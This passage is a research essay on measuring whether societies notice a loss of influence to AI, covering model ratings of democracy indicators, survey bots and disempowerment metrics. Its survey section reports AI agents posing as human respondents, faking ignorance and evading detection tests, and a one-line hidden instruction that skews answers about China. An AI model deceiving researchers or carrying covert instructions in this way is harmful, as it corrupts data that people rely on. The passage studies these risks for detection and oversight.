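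The models' training data may also have included the answers. V-Dem published its 2023 scores before developers trained the three newer models. The training data for GPT-4o and Llama was too early to include those scores, but earlier editions were public, and about 90% of the codes were the same in 2023 as in 2022. Copying the previous year's codes would have beaten every model in the table by a wide margin, so the models were evidently not reproducing V-Dem's data from memory, though they could still have memorized parts of it.

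A related test by Denney and DiGiuseppe gives weak evidence of this. JEV placed European parties from left to right given only their names. Its placements matched scores based on party manifestos better for parties that a well-known expert survey had covered (a correlation of 0.62) than for the rest (0.47). Memorizing the survey would produce this pattern, but so would having more information about the countries it covered. A cleaner test would record the models' ratings for a given year before V-Dem publishes its own for that year.

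The last column of the table is the most relevant to detecting change. All five models did worse on the 877 codes that had changed, and each matched fewer than two in five. Those cases may be harder for anyone to rate, or the models may have been describing the country as it used to be. Either way, a model that relies only on its training data cannot reflect anything that happened after its training.

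### Eleven cents a year

The case for using AI anyway is strong. At the prices Denney and DiGiuseppe paid, GPT-6 Luna could rate all 53 indicators in 171 countries for about 11 cents, while V-Dem needs thousands of specialists. Researchers could afford to repeat the ratings every month, which can reveal slow trends sooner. They could also cover towns and ministries that no expert panel will ever rate.

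Models do much better when they have a text to read. GPT-6 Luna's placements of 18 British party manifestos on economic policy correlated at 0.98 with those of political scientists. A model that reads new court rulings, local newspapers and procurement notices could find changes that a panel of five busy academics would miss.

AI could also help if experts become more pessimistic over the years, because researchers can store a downloadable model and use it to apply the same standards to documents from 2005 and 2035. A constant bias does little harm to a trend, but changing models midway can distort it badly. Replacing GPT-4o with Llama would have immediately raised the world's average rating by 0.78 points, on scales that typically have four or five steps.

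### Respondents who may not exist

Surveys have a more basic problem, because some respondents may be AI programs. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that takes online surveys by itself. It gives each fake respondent an age, income, education, party and home state, remembers that respondent's earlier answers, and types at human speed with plausible typos. In 6,000 trials of the questions researchers use to catch inattentive people and bots, it made ten mistakes. When a question asked for something few humans can do, such as reciting the Constitution, it usually declined.

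The program also faked ignorance, which is a problem for tests of public knowledge. Its fake respondents with postgraduate degrees named 95.5% of state capitals correctly, and those who had not finished high school named 30%. A pollster would see the usual relationship between education and knowledge and have no reason for suspicion. In seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 American presidential election, just 10 to 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead.

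Westwood showed what such a program can do but didn't show how many are in use. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that passing a single survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that tracks its members for months. One coauthor works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey respondents, and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of those from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood replied that outsiders couldn't check the detection tool.

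The best evidence so far comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and kept the five that people rarely failed but AI agents often did. Of the in-person participants, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. Online, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific, not statistically distinguishable from the in-person rate, to 41% on Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed were probably people pasting in text. An agent whose designer knew all the tests escaped detection, but it cost $6.23 per survey to run, and the survey paid $1.

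In 2026, AI-generated responses were still fairly rare on good survey platforms, but not on bad ones. The main protection is the cost of running a capable AI agent, and *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026) reports that such costs have been falling quickly. Open surveys that recruit through social media are more exposed. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes one that received 32 responses in its first three weeks and 2,334 in the fourth, most of them apparently written by AI. Surveys that recruit by post from address lists, as Pew does in the United States, are probably safe from fake respondents, though real respondents can still ask a chatbot for answers.

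Zhang and colleagues ended their survey by asking how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Respondents who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, and those who passed gave 1.04. The suspect responses raised Mechanical Turk's overall average far above that of the people interviewed in person, and the difference was no longer significant once the researchers removed those responses.

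### Indicators that are wrong together

Each of these errors would be easier to catch if other indicators contradicted it, which is why researchers test for convergent validity, meaning whether different measures of the same thing agree. But an expert might ask a chatbot to summarise the year's politics before rating a country, a survey respondent might ask one for the answers, and a newsroom might use one to decide which documents a reporter should look into. If they all used the same few models, the rating, the survey and the news coverage would no longer be separate sources.

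Suppose two indicators each equal the truth plus an error they share and an error of their own. Suppose also that the truth has a variance of 1 and that the truth and the three errors are unrelated to one another.

| | Variance of shared error | Variance of each one's own error | Correlation between the indicators | Correlation of each with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No common source | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
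| Some reliance on the same AI | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Heavy reliance on the same AI | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

In the bottom row, AI has removed most of the careless mistakes that made the two indicators disagree, but it has also introduced errors that they share. They now do very well on the usual test, although each is less accurate than before. Without the shared errors, removing the careless mistakes would raise the correlation with the truth to 0.89. Whether AI makes the indicators more or less accurate therefore depends on how often the models are wrong in the same way.

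Denney and DiGiuseppe provide some evidence that models often share errors. Seven models judged which of two people had explained interest rates more knowledgeably. Each agreed with the majority of the other models 87% to 95% of the time, but with human raters only 74% to 82% of the time. Part of this gap comes from inconsistency in the human ratings, since two human judgements of the same pair matched only about 75% of the time. The figures also cover different sets of pairs. They don't prove that the models share errors, but they do show that agreement among models is a poor substitute for checking them against people.

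An error about AI's role would be especially hard to find. A ministry's published rules may state that an official reviews every automated decision, even if officials now approve nearly all of them. The expert, the respondent and the journalist would each get the official account from models trained on those rules, and all three indicators would wrongly show that people were still in charge. This could happen without anyone lying or any model being biased in favour of AI.

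Deliberate distortion would also be easy. When Westwood added one sentence telling the program never to answer negatively about China, the share of its answers that named China as America's main military rival fell from 86% to 12%. A company or government that controlled a widely used model could add a similar instruction about AI.

### Keeping a human check

The most useful safeguard is a random sample that people code without AI's help. Suppose a model classifies 100,000 news articles and labels 12% of them as reporting on a government's use of AI. Human coders then read 1,000 of the same articles, chosen at random, and find that the model wrongly excluded 4% of the sample and wrongly included 1%. The corrected estimate is 12 + 4 − 1, or 15%. Its standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for an estimate from the human sample alone. Without the model, people would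 have to read about 2,500 articles to reach the same precision. The coders need a new sample every year because the model's mistakes may change as the news changes.

For surveys, the equivalent is a small in-person sample alongside the large online one. Zhang and colleagues used such a sample to tell a failed test from an unfair test. They also recommend varying the detection tests, since agents can learn to pass any published test. Tchernichovski and Jacoby suggest watching for answers that become too similar, because many copies of one model vary less than people do. They also expect a move towards video and biometric checks, but warn that these are a form of surveillance, which undocumented workers and political minorities have good reason to refuse, so a survey free of bots could still miss some of the people with the least influence.

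Archives make it possible to find errors later. Researchers can store the original answers and documents, the exact instructions they gave a model and, where its developer allows it, the model itself. Others can then repeat the work with different models or with none. A dated record of every change to the data would have made the three altered figures for China much easier to spot. Business Ready, the World Bank's replacement for Doing Business, first appeared in 2024. It combines experts' answers with surveys of firms and publishes the detailed data behind its scores.

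However, if the experts, respondents and reporters had all consulted the same model before answering, the archived originals would already contain its mistakes, and the archive couldn't show what they would have said without it. At least one indicator therefore has to come from observations made without AI, such as a researcher's count of how often officials in a benefits office read the file before clicking "approve".

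## How could the capacity to notice a loss of influence to AI be measured directly?

Whether a society notices a loss of influence has to be measured separately from the size of the loss. Counting how often officials read a file before clicking "approve" would show how much influence they still have over benefit claims, but not whether anyone outside the office knew. Officials in one country might hand half their decisions to software after years of public argument, while officials in another quietly hand over a tenth. The second country would have lost less influence but failed to notice the loss.

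Most existing proposals measure influence rather than the ability to notice its loss. They are still useful because determining whether a society has missed a loss requires separate evidence that the loss happened.

### How much influence have people lost?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues suggest metrics for the economy, culture and politics in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They did not collect data for these metrics, but other people's data partly cover them.

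| Proposed metric | Data available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP | Long official series | Wages don't show who makes the decisions |
| AI's share of GDP | Partial figures on spending | The price of AI differs from what it contributes |
| Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Official surveys count firms that use AI, not decisions | Firms may disagree about who made a decision |
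| Share of widely consumed content made by AI | Figures from some platforms | Much content has mixed authorship |
| Relationships between people and AI | Surveys of use | Depth is hard to measure |
| Complexity of legislation | The laws themselves, which are public | Laws were complex before AI |
| AI's role in courts, policy and security | Incomplete public registers | Security agencies keep secrets |
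| How well democratic mechanisms work | Studies comparing public opinion with policy | The link was weak before AI |

Labour's share of GDP has the best data. Kulveit and colleagues report that it has stayed at around 60% in the United States for over a century, and that consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. They take these figures as evidence that the economy is mostly people producing things for other people. A steep fall in either figure would be a serious warning. But a manager who approves whatever the software recommends may earn the same salary as before, so people could lose much of their say at work while labour's share stayed at 60%.

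AI's share of GDP is hard to define. Suppose a law firm earns £1 million from contracts and pays £50,000 a year for software that drafts most of them. AI's share of the firm's income is 5% by cost but more than half by work done. If competition halved the price of the software, the share by cost would fall to 2.5%, even though the lawyers relied on the software just as much. The international standard for national accounts that the United Nations adopted in 2025 recommends showing AI separately as a kind of software, which would help measure only the cost.

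AI's measured share of culture depends on whether researchers count what AI produces or what people consume. In November 2025 the music service Deezer reported that AI-generated tracks made up 34% of daily uploads but only about 0.5% of listening. Kulveit and colleagues ask about "widely-consumed" content, so listening is the better measure for music.

Researchers can calculate the complexity of legislation from its text. Daniel Katz and Michael Bommarito (2014), for example, ranked parts of the United States Code by complexity, based on their structure, language and cross-references. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using complexity as a sign of how well people can understand the law. AI could make that sign less reliable by drafting short, clear laws that no legislator had thought about.

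The effectiveness of democracy is harder still to measure. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared American public opinion with government policy on 1,779 questions from 1981 to 2002. They found that average citizens had little independent influence, while economic elites and business groups had a lot. Other political scientists dispute the size of the gap, but the study shows that researchers can measure citizens' influence on policy. It also shows that there may never have been a healthy level of influence to use as a baseline.

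### An index of power between people

*The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, proposes a composite index of who holds power over whom as AI spreads. It starts with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. Following the political scientist Robert Dahl, the paper describes one group's power over another by the first group's resources, the means it uses, which of the second group's actions it can affect, how much it changes the probability of each action, and the costs to both groups.

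That makes six entries for each relationship. Four groups have 12 one-way relationships, so even a simple version would need 72 entries. Kim and colleagues describe some of these entries, such as the technology sector using its money to attract talent from academia, but don't measure any. They recommend that experts from all four groups first agree on indicators through repeated rounds of anonymous consultation.

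The index would be useful for tracking whether AI companies are gaining power over everyone else, which is a serious danger in itself. But its definition of power covers only relations among people, so under that definition AI can't hold any. If a technology company, a ministry, a university and a charity all let AI make most of their decisions, they might still have as much power over one another as before, in which case the index would hardly change.

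Kim and colleagues also focus on power that one group actively exercises over another. They mention the political theorist Steven Lukes's idea that power can also shape what people want, until they accept decisions as natural or inevitable. People would find it especially hard to notice a loss of influence they had accepted in this way.

### How quickly does a society establish the facts?

Other proposals come closer to measuring noticing. Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, uses the term "epistemic security" for a society's capacity to keep a shared reality and make accountable decisions when some people are trying to deceive it. Ferrara suggests five measures:

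- authenticity coverage, the share of widely seen media whose origin people can verify;
- correction latency, the time a community takes to agree on whether something is genuine, including how far the correction spreads;
- manipulation susceptibility, or how much synthetic content changes people's beliefs or behaviour in controlled tests;
- verification load, the resources and friction involved in checking claims, including the burden on honest people;
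- attribution stability, or how reliably investigators can trace content to its source as deceivers adapt.

Ferrara expects correction latency and verification load to rise, but reports no data on any of the five.

A robocall from January 2024 shows what measuring correction latency would take. On 21 January, a recording imitating President Biden's voice urged people in New Hampshire to save their vote for November instead of voting in the primary. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* says the call reached about 25,000 voters. The state's attorney general said the next day that the calls appeared to be fake, so the official correction took about a day. The full correction latency would run until most of the people who had heard the call knew it was fake, and only repeated surveys of those people could have found that date.

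Correction latency resembles a detection lag, but it starts when someone makes a doubtful claim in public. Staff at a benefits office could gradually stop overruling the software without the office ever making a false statement, so there would be nothing to correct.

Verification load affects how long corrections take. Suppose a ministry can check 300 public submissions a week. If AI makes them so easy to write that 400 arrive each week, the backlog grows by 100 a week, and after 30 weeks a new submission waits ten weeks. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* adds that officials may misread the submissions they do check, because a well-written letter no longer shows that its sender put much thought or effort into it.

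A low verification load can be a bad sign, since a newsroom that has stopped checking its stories has no load. The figure is therefore useful only alongside the share of false claims that get through. *Epistemic Destabilization* proposes a related signal, "validator fatigue", with a threshold adjusted to each field, as one of four signs that a system for checking knowledge is collapsing. The paper provides a method and ways to prove the theory wrong but analyses no data.

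A different approach is to test people's abilities. Yang and colleagues name cognitive offloading as one way AI could weaken collective reasoning. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) studied it in a series of randomised trials and found that AI assistance made people give up sooner and perform worse without it. Most earlier evidence came from surveys and interviews, which can't separate the effect of AI from the habits of people who choose to use it. The trials are much better evidence of cause, but they tested individuals, and an institution might still catch errors that its members would miss on their own.

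*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* suggests that curiosity, the ability to spot a gap in one's own knowledge and frame a new question, would also be worth testing. It warns that AI agents could weaken this ability by solving problems before people have put them into words. Someone who had lost it might still answer every survey question correctly but never think to ask how the benefits office reaches its decisions.

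### Would it help to combine existing indicators?

Disinformation researchers have already tried combining indicators. *Resilience to Online Disinformation* (Humprecht, Esser and Van Aelst, 2020) scored 18 Western democracies on populism, polarisation, trust in news, the strength of public broadcasting, how far audiences share the same news sources, media market size and social media use. Most of northern and western Europe came out as resilient. Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain formed a more vulnerable group, and the United States was in a group of its own.

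The seven scores explained 83% of the differences between countries in how many people said they had recently come across made-up stories. But as Humprecht and colleagues point out, people who believe a made-up story won't report it. A thoroughly deceived country could therefore look resilient. Polarisation and shared news sources also had the opposite effect to the one the researchers predicted.

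When Humprecht and colleagues used V-Dem's expert ratings of disinformation instead, most of the effects went in the expected direction, but the scores explained only 40% of the differences. Seven unrelated variables would, on average, explain about 41% of the differences among 18 countries by chance. Unless the 40% was already adjusted for the number of variables, it is no better than chance.

*Disinformation Resilience in Backsliding Democracies* (Peißker, Cowburn and Klinger, 2025) extended the framework to Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia. People in Poland trusted the media more than people in the other three countries did, although the governing party had taken over the state broadcaster. Trust in media that politicians control may make a society less resilient, so the paper made the effect of trust depend on the degree of political control, and added a score for civil society.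 With these changes, Hungary fell to last place among the 20 European countries in the sample.

An index of noticing would face the same difficulty, because trust in a statistical office speeds uptake only if the office is honest, and prevents it otherwise. Humprecht and colleagues also found, in a survey of six countries, that different factors made people resilient in different countries, which is a problem for any index that uses the same weights everywhere.

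Even without that problem, the choice of weights can determine the ranking. For example, two invented countries might have scores out of 100 for statistical capacity, press freedom and public knowledge, which represent sensing, circulation and uptake respectively.

| | Arden | Belmar |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 90 | 60 |
| Circulation | 80 | 65 |
| Uptake | 40 | 80 |
| **Average with equal weights** | **70.0** | **68.3** |
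| **Average with half the weight on uptake** | **62.5** | **71.3** |
| **Cube root of the three scores multiplied together** | **66.0** | **67.8** |

Arden leads if the three scores count equally. Belmar leads if uptake counts for more than 36% and sensing and circulation split the rest equally. Belmar also leads if researchers multiply the scores. Multiplying better reflects a chain in which every step is necessary, because a very low score lowers the result more than averaging would.

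None of these choices is obviously wrong. Kim and colleagues plan to follow the OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre's handbook on composite indices, which recommends testing how much the results depend on such choices. If every possible set of weights were equally likely, Arden's average would be higher 58% of the time, so publishing a ranking of the two would be misleading.

Esser, Solis, Chan and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten such indexes in *Resilience and vulnerability to misinformation and disinformation in political information environments* and came to a similar conclusion. Most of the indexes rely on indirect signs, so their scores are useful for comparing conditions but don't estimate how much disinformation a country has. They advise caution with rankings and often recommend several complementary measures.

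Combining general indicators would also leave AI out. Arden and Belmar could both improve all three scores without anyone in either country finding out who makes decisions at the benefits office.

### An illustration with ten transfers

A more direct method would be to measure how long a country took to notice particular transfers of decisions to AI. The example here is only an illustration, with invented cases and figures. Researchers choose ten kinds of decision that people used to make and AI now largely makes. For each, they find four dates:

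1. the transfer, which they define as the first year in which people changed fewer than 10% of the AI's recommendations;
2. the first official record, such as an audit, a court ruling or an entry in a public register;
3. the first report in any of a fixed list of major news outlets;
4. the first survey in which more than half of respondents knew that AI largely made the decision, after a correction for guessing.

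The table gives the last three dates in years after the transfer. Researchers followed each case for ten years.

| Decision | Official record | News report | Most people know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking school exams | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Allocating school places | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Flagging benefit fraud | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Ranking news online | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Approving loans | 1 | 4 | 9 |
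| Pricing insurance | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Assessing prisoners for parole | 1 | 3 | Not within 10 |
| Choosing whose taxes to audit | 2 | 6 | Not within 10 |
| Ordering hospital waiting lists | 1 | 5 | Not within 10 |

The last column shows the detection lag, which has a median of 8.5 years. Leaving out the three cases that most people still didn't know about would give an average of only 6.3 years, because those are the slowest cases.

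The dates also show where the delay arises. The median time was 1.5 years from the transfer to the first record of it by an official or a reporter, 1.5 years from that record to the first major news report, and five years from the news report until most people knew. (These medians don't have to add up to the median total delay.) This imaginary country would benefit more from better ways of informing the public than from faster official records.

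Long lags are plausible, since most of the users Eslami and colleagues interviewed still didn't know about Facebook's algorithm after about seven years. But few past transfers are likely to have surveys from the right years, and asking people today when they first learned of something would be a poor substitute because many won't remember. Researchers would do better to start with recent transfers and survey people regularly from now on.

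Ten cases also give an imprecise estimate. Even if they were a random sample of all transfers, the true median could plausibly be anywhere from four years to more than ten. A ten-year lag also takes ten years to measure, by which time AI and the news media may have changed. A quicker measure would be the share of people who know about a transfer two years after it happened. Researchers could update it every year with new cases.

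Knowledge is shared when most people know something and assume that others know it too. A second survey question could ask respondents whether they think most people know that AI makes the decision.

### The transfers nobody documented

The most serious objection is that the ten can't include transfers nobody has discovered. If another ten were still undocumented after a decade, the public would have learned of only seven of the 20 within ten years, and the true median would be more than ten years instead of 8.5.

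A method ecologists use to count fish they can't see could help estimate how many transfers of influence to AI go unnoticed. Suppose auditors find 40 transfers, journalists separately find 30, and 12 are on both lists. The auditors have found 12 of the journalists' 30, or 40%. If they have also found 40% of all transfers, the total is 100. The two groups have found 58 between them, so 42 would remain undiscovered.

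This method works only if the searches are independent. If journalists get many of their stories from audit reports, the overlap might be 24 instead of 12. The same calculation would then give a total of 50, with only four undiscovered. The method also misses transfers that neither group can find, such as those inside a security agency.

Random inspections of public bodies and companies would be better. Inspectors could examine decision logs whether or not anyone suspected a transfer of influence to AI. If they found a six-year-old transfer that nobody outside had reported, they would record a lag of more than six years. Publishing the finding might end the lag, but the inspectors would already have recorded its length.

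The inspectors would need legal access, because organisations that volunteered would probably have less to hide. They would also need usable logs. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* recommends decision records, among other measures, to keep institutions accountable, and inspectors could use the same records to date transfers of influence to AI.

### Who really makes the decision?

Influence is hard to define, and the definition affects the date on which it counts as lost. If officials change 30% of an AI's recommendations and that share falls by three points a year, it drops below 10% in the seventh year and below 5% in the ninth. Moving the threshold from 10% to 5% would therefore shorten the measured lag between loss and detection by two years, even though nobody would have noticed the loss any sooner. Researchers should choose the threshold before they see the dates and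 check whether a different one changes their conclusions.

A low rate of changes could also mean that the software is good. An official who reads every file and agrees with 99% of the recommendations still has influence, because she would object if the software started making mistakes. To tell her apart from a colleague who approves everything, researchers could mix invented claims in with the real ones and reverse the software's recommendation on a random half of them. The software's influence would then be:

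share approved when it recommends approval − share approved when it recommends refusal

If officials approved 90% of the invented claims when the software recommended approval and 20% when it recommended refusal, the software's influence would be 70 percentage points. In an office where officials judged the claims for themselves, the figures might be 60% and 50%, a difference of 10 points. This measure is close to what Kim and colleagues call the "degree" of power, which is how much one party changes the probability of another's action, though they apply it only to people.

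The experiment could miss influence that people have at an earlier stage, since officials may follow the software closely because elected politicians wrote its rules. A list of ten decisions also can't cover the cultural side of gradual disempowerment. If people come to prefer AI companions to friends, for example, researchers have no office to inspect or recommendation to reverse.

### Telling help from loss of control

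Handing a decision to AI can be a good idea. Kulveit and colleagues list as an open research question how AI that extends human abilities differs from AI that displaces human influence. For beliefs, *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) distinguishes assisted offloading, where the AI supplies reasons or comparisons and the person works through them, from automated offloading, where the person takes much less part. It also distinguishes effects that stay confined to one belief, such as which shop to visit, from those that spread to many others.

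Researchers can measure a detection lag without settling which transfers of influence are harmful. A society should be able to notice helpful transfers too, since people need to know about a change before they can judge it. But people may hear about harmful transfers sooner if they cause scandals, as one might expect with exam marking or benefit fraud. If both kinds are counted together, a country with more scandals could have a shorter median lag even if it were no better at noticing transfers in general.

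Researchers should therefore report separate lags for transfers that leave people in control and those that don't. The people who classify the cases shouldn't know how long each took to become public, because a long delay might bias them towards judging that people had lost control. They could ask whether the organisation can stop using the AI, whether anyone independent checks its results, and whether the staff could still do the work themselves. Staff can demonstrate this last ability by working without the AI for a day. The answers may change over time. Doctors who have just started using software to read scans can probably still read them well without it, but their successors may never have learned how. In that case, researchers should date the loss of control from when the doctors could no longer check the software, not from when the hospital bought it.
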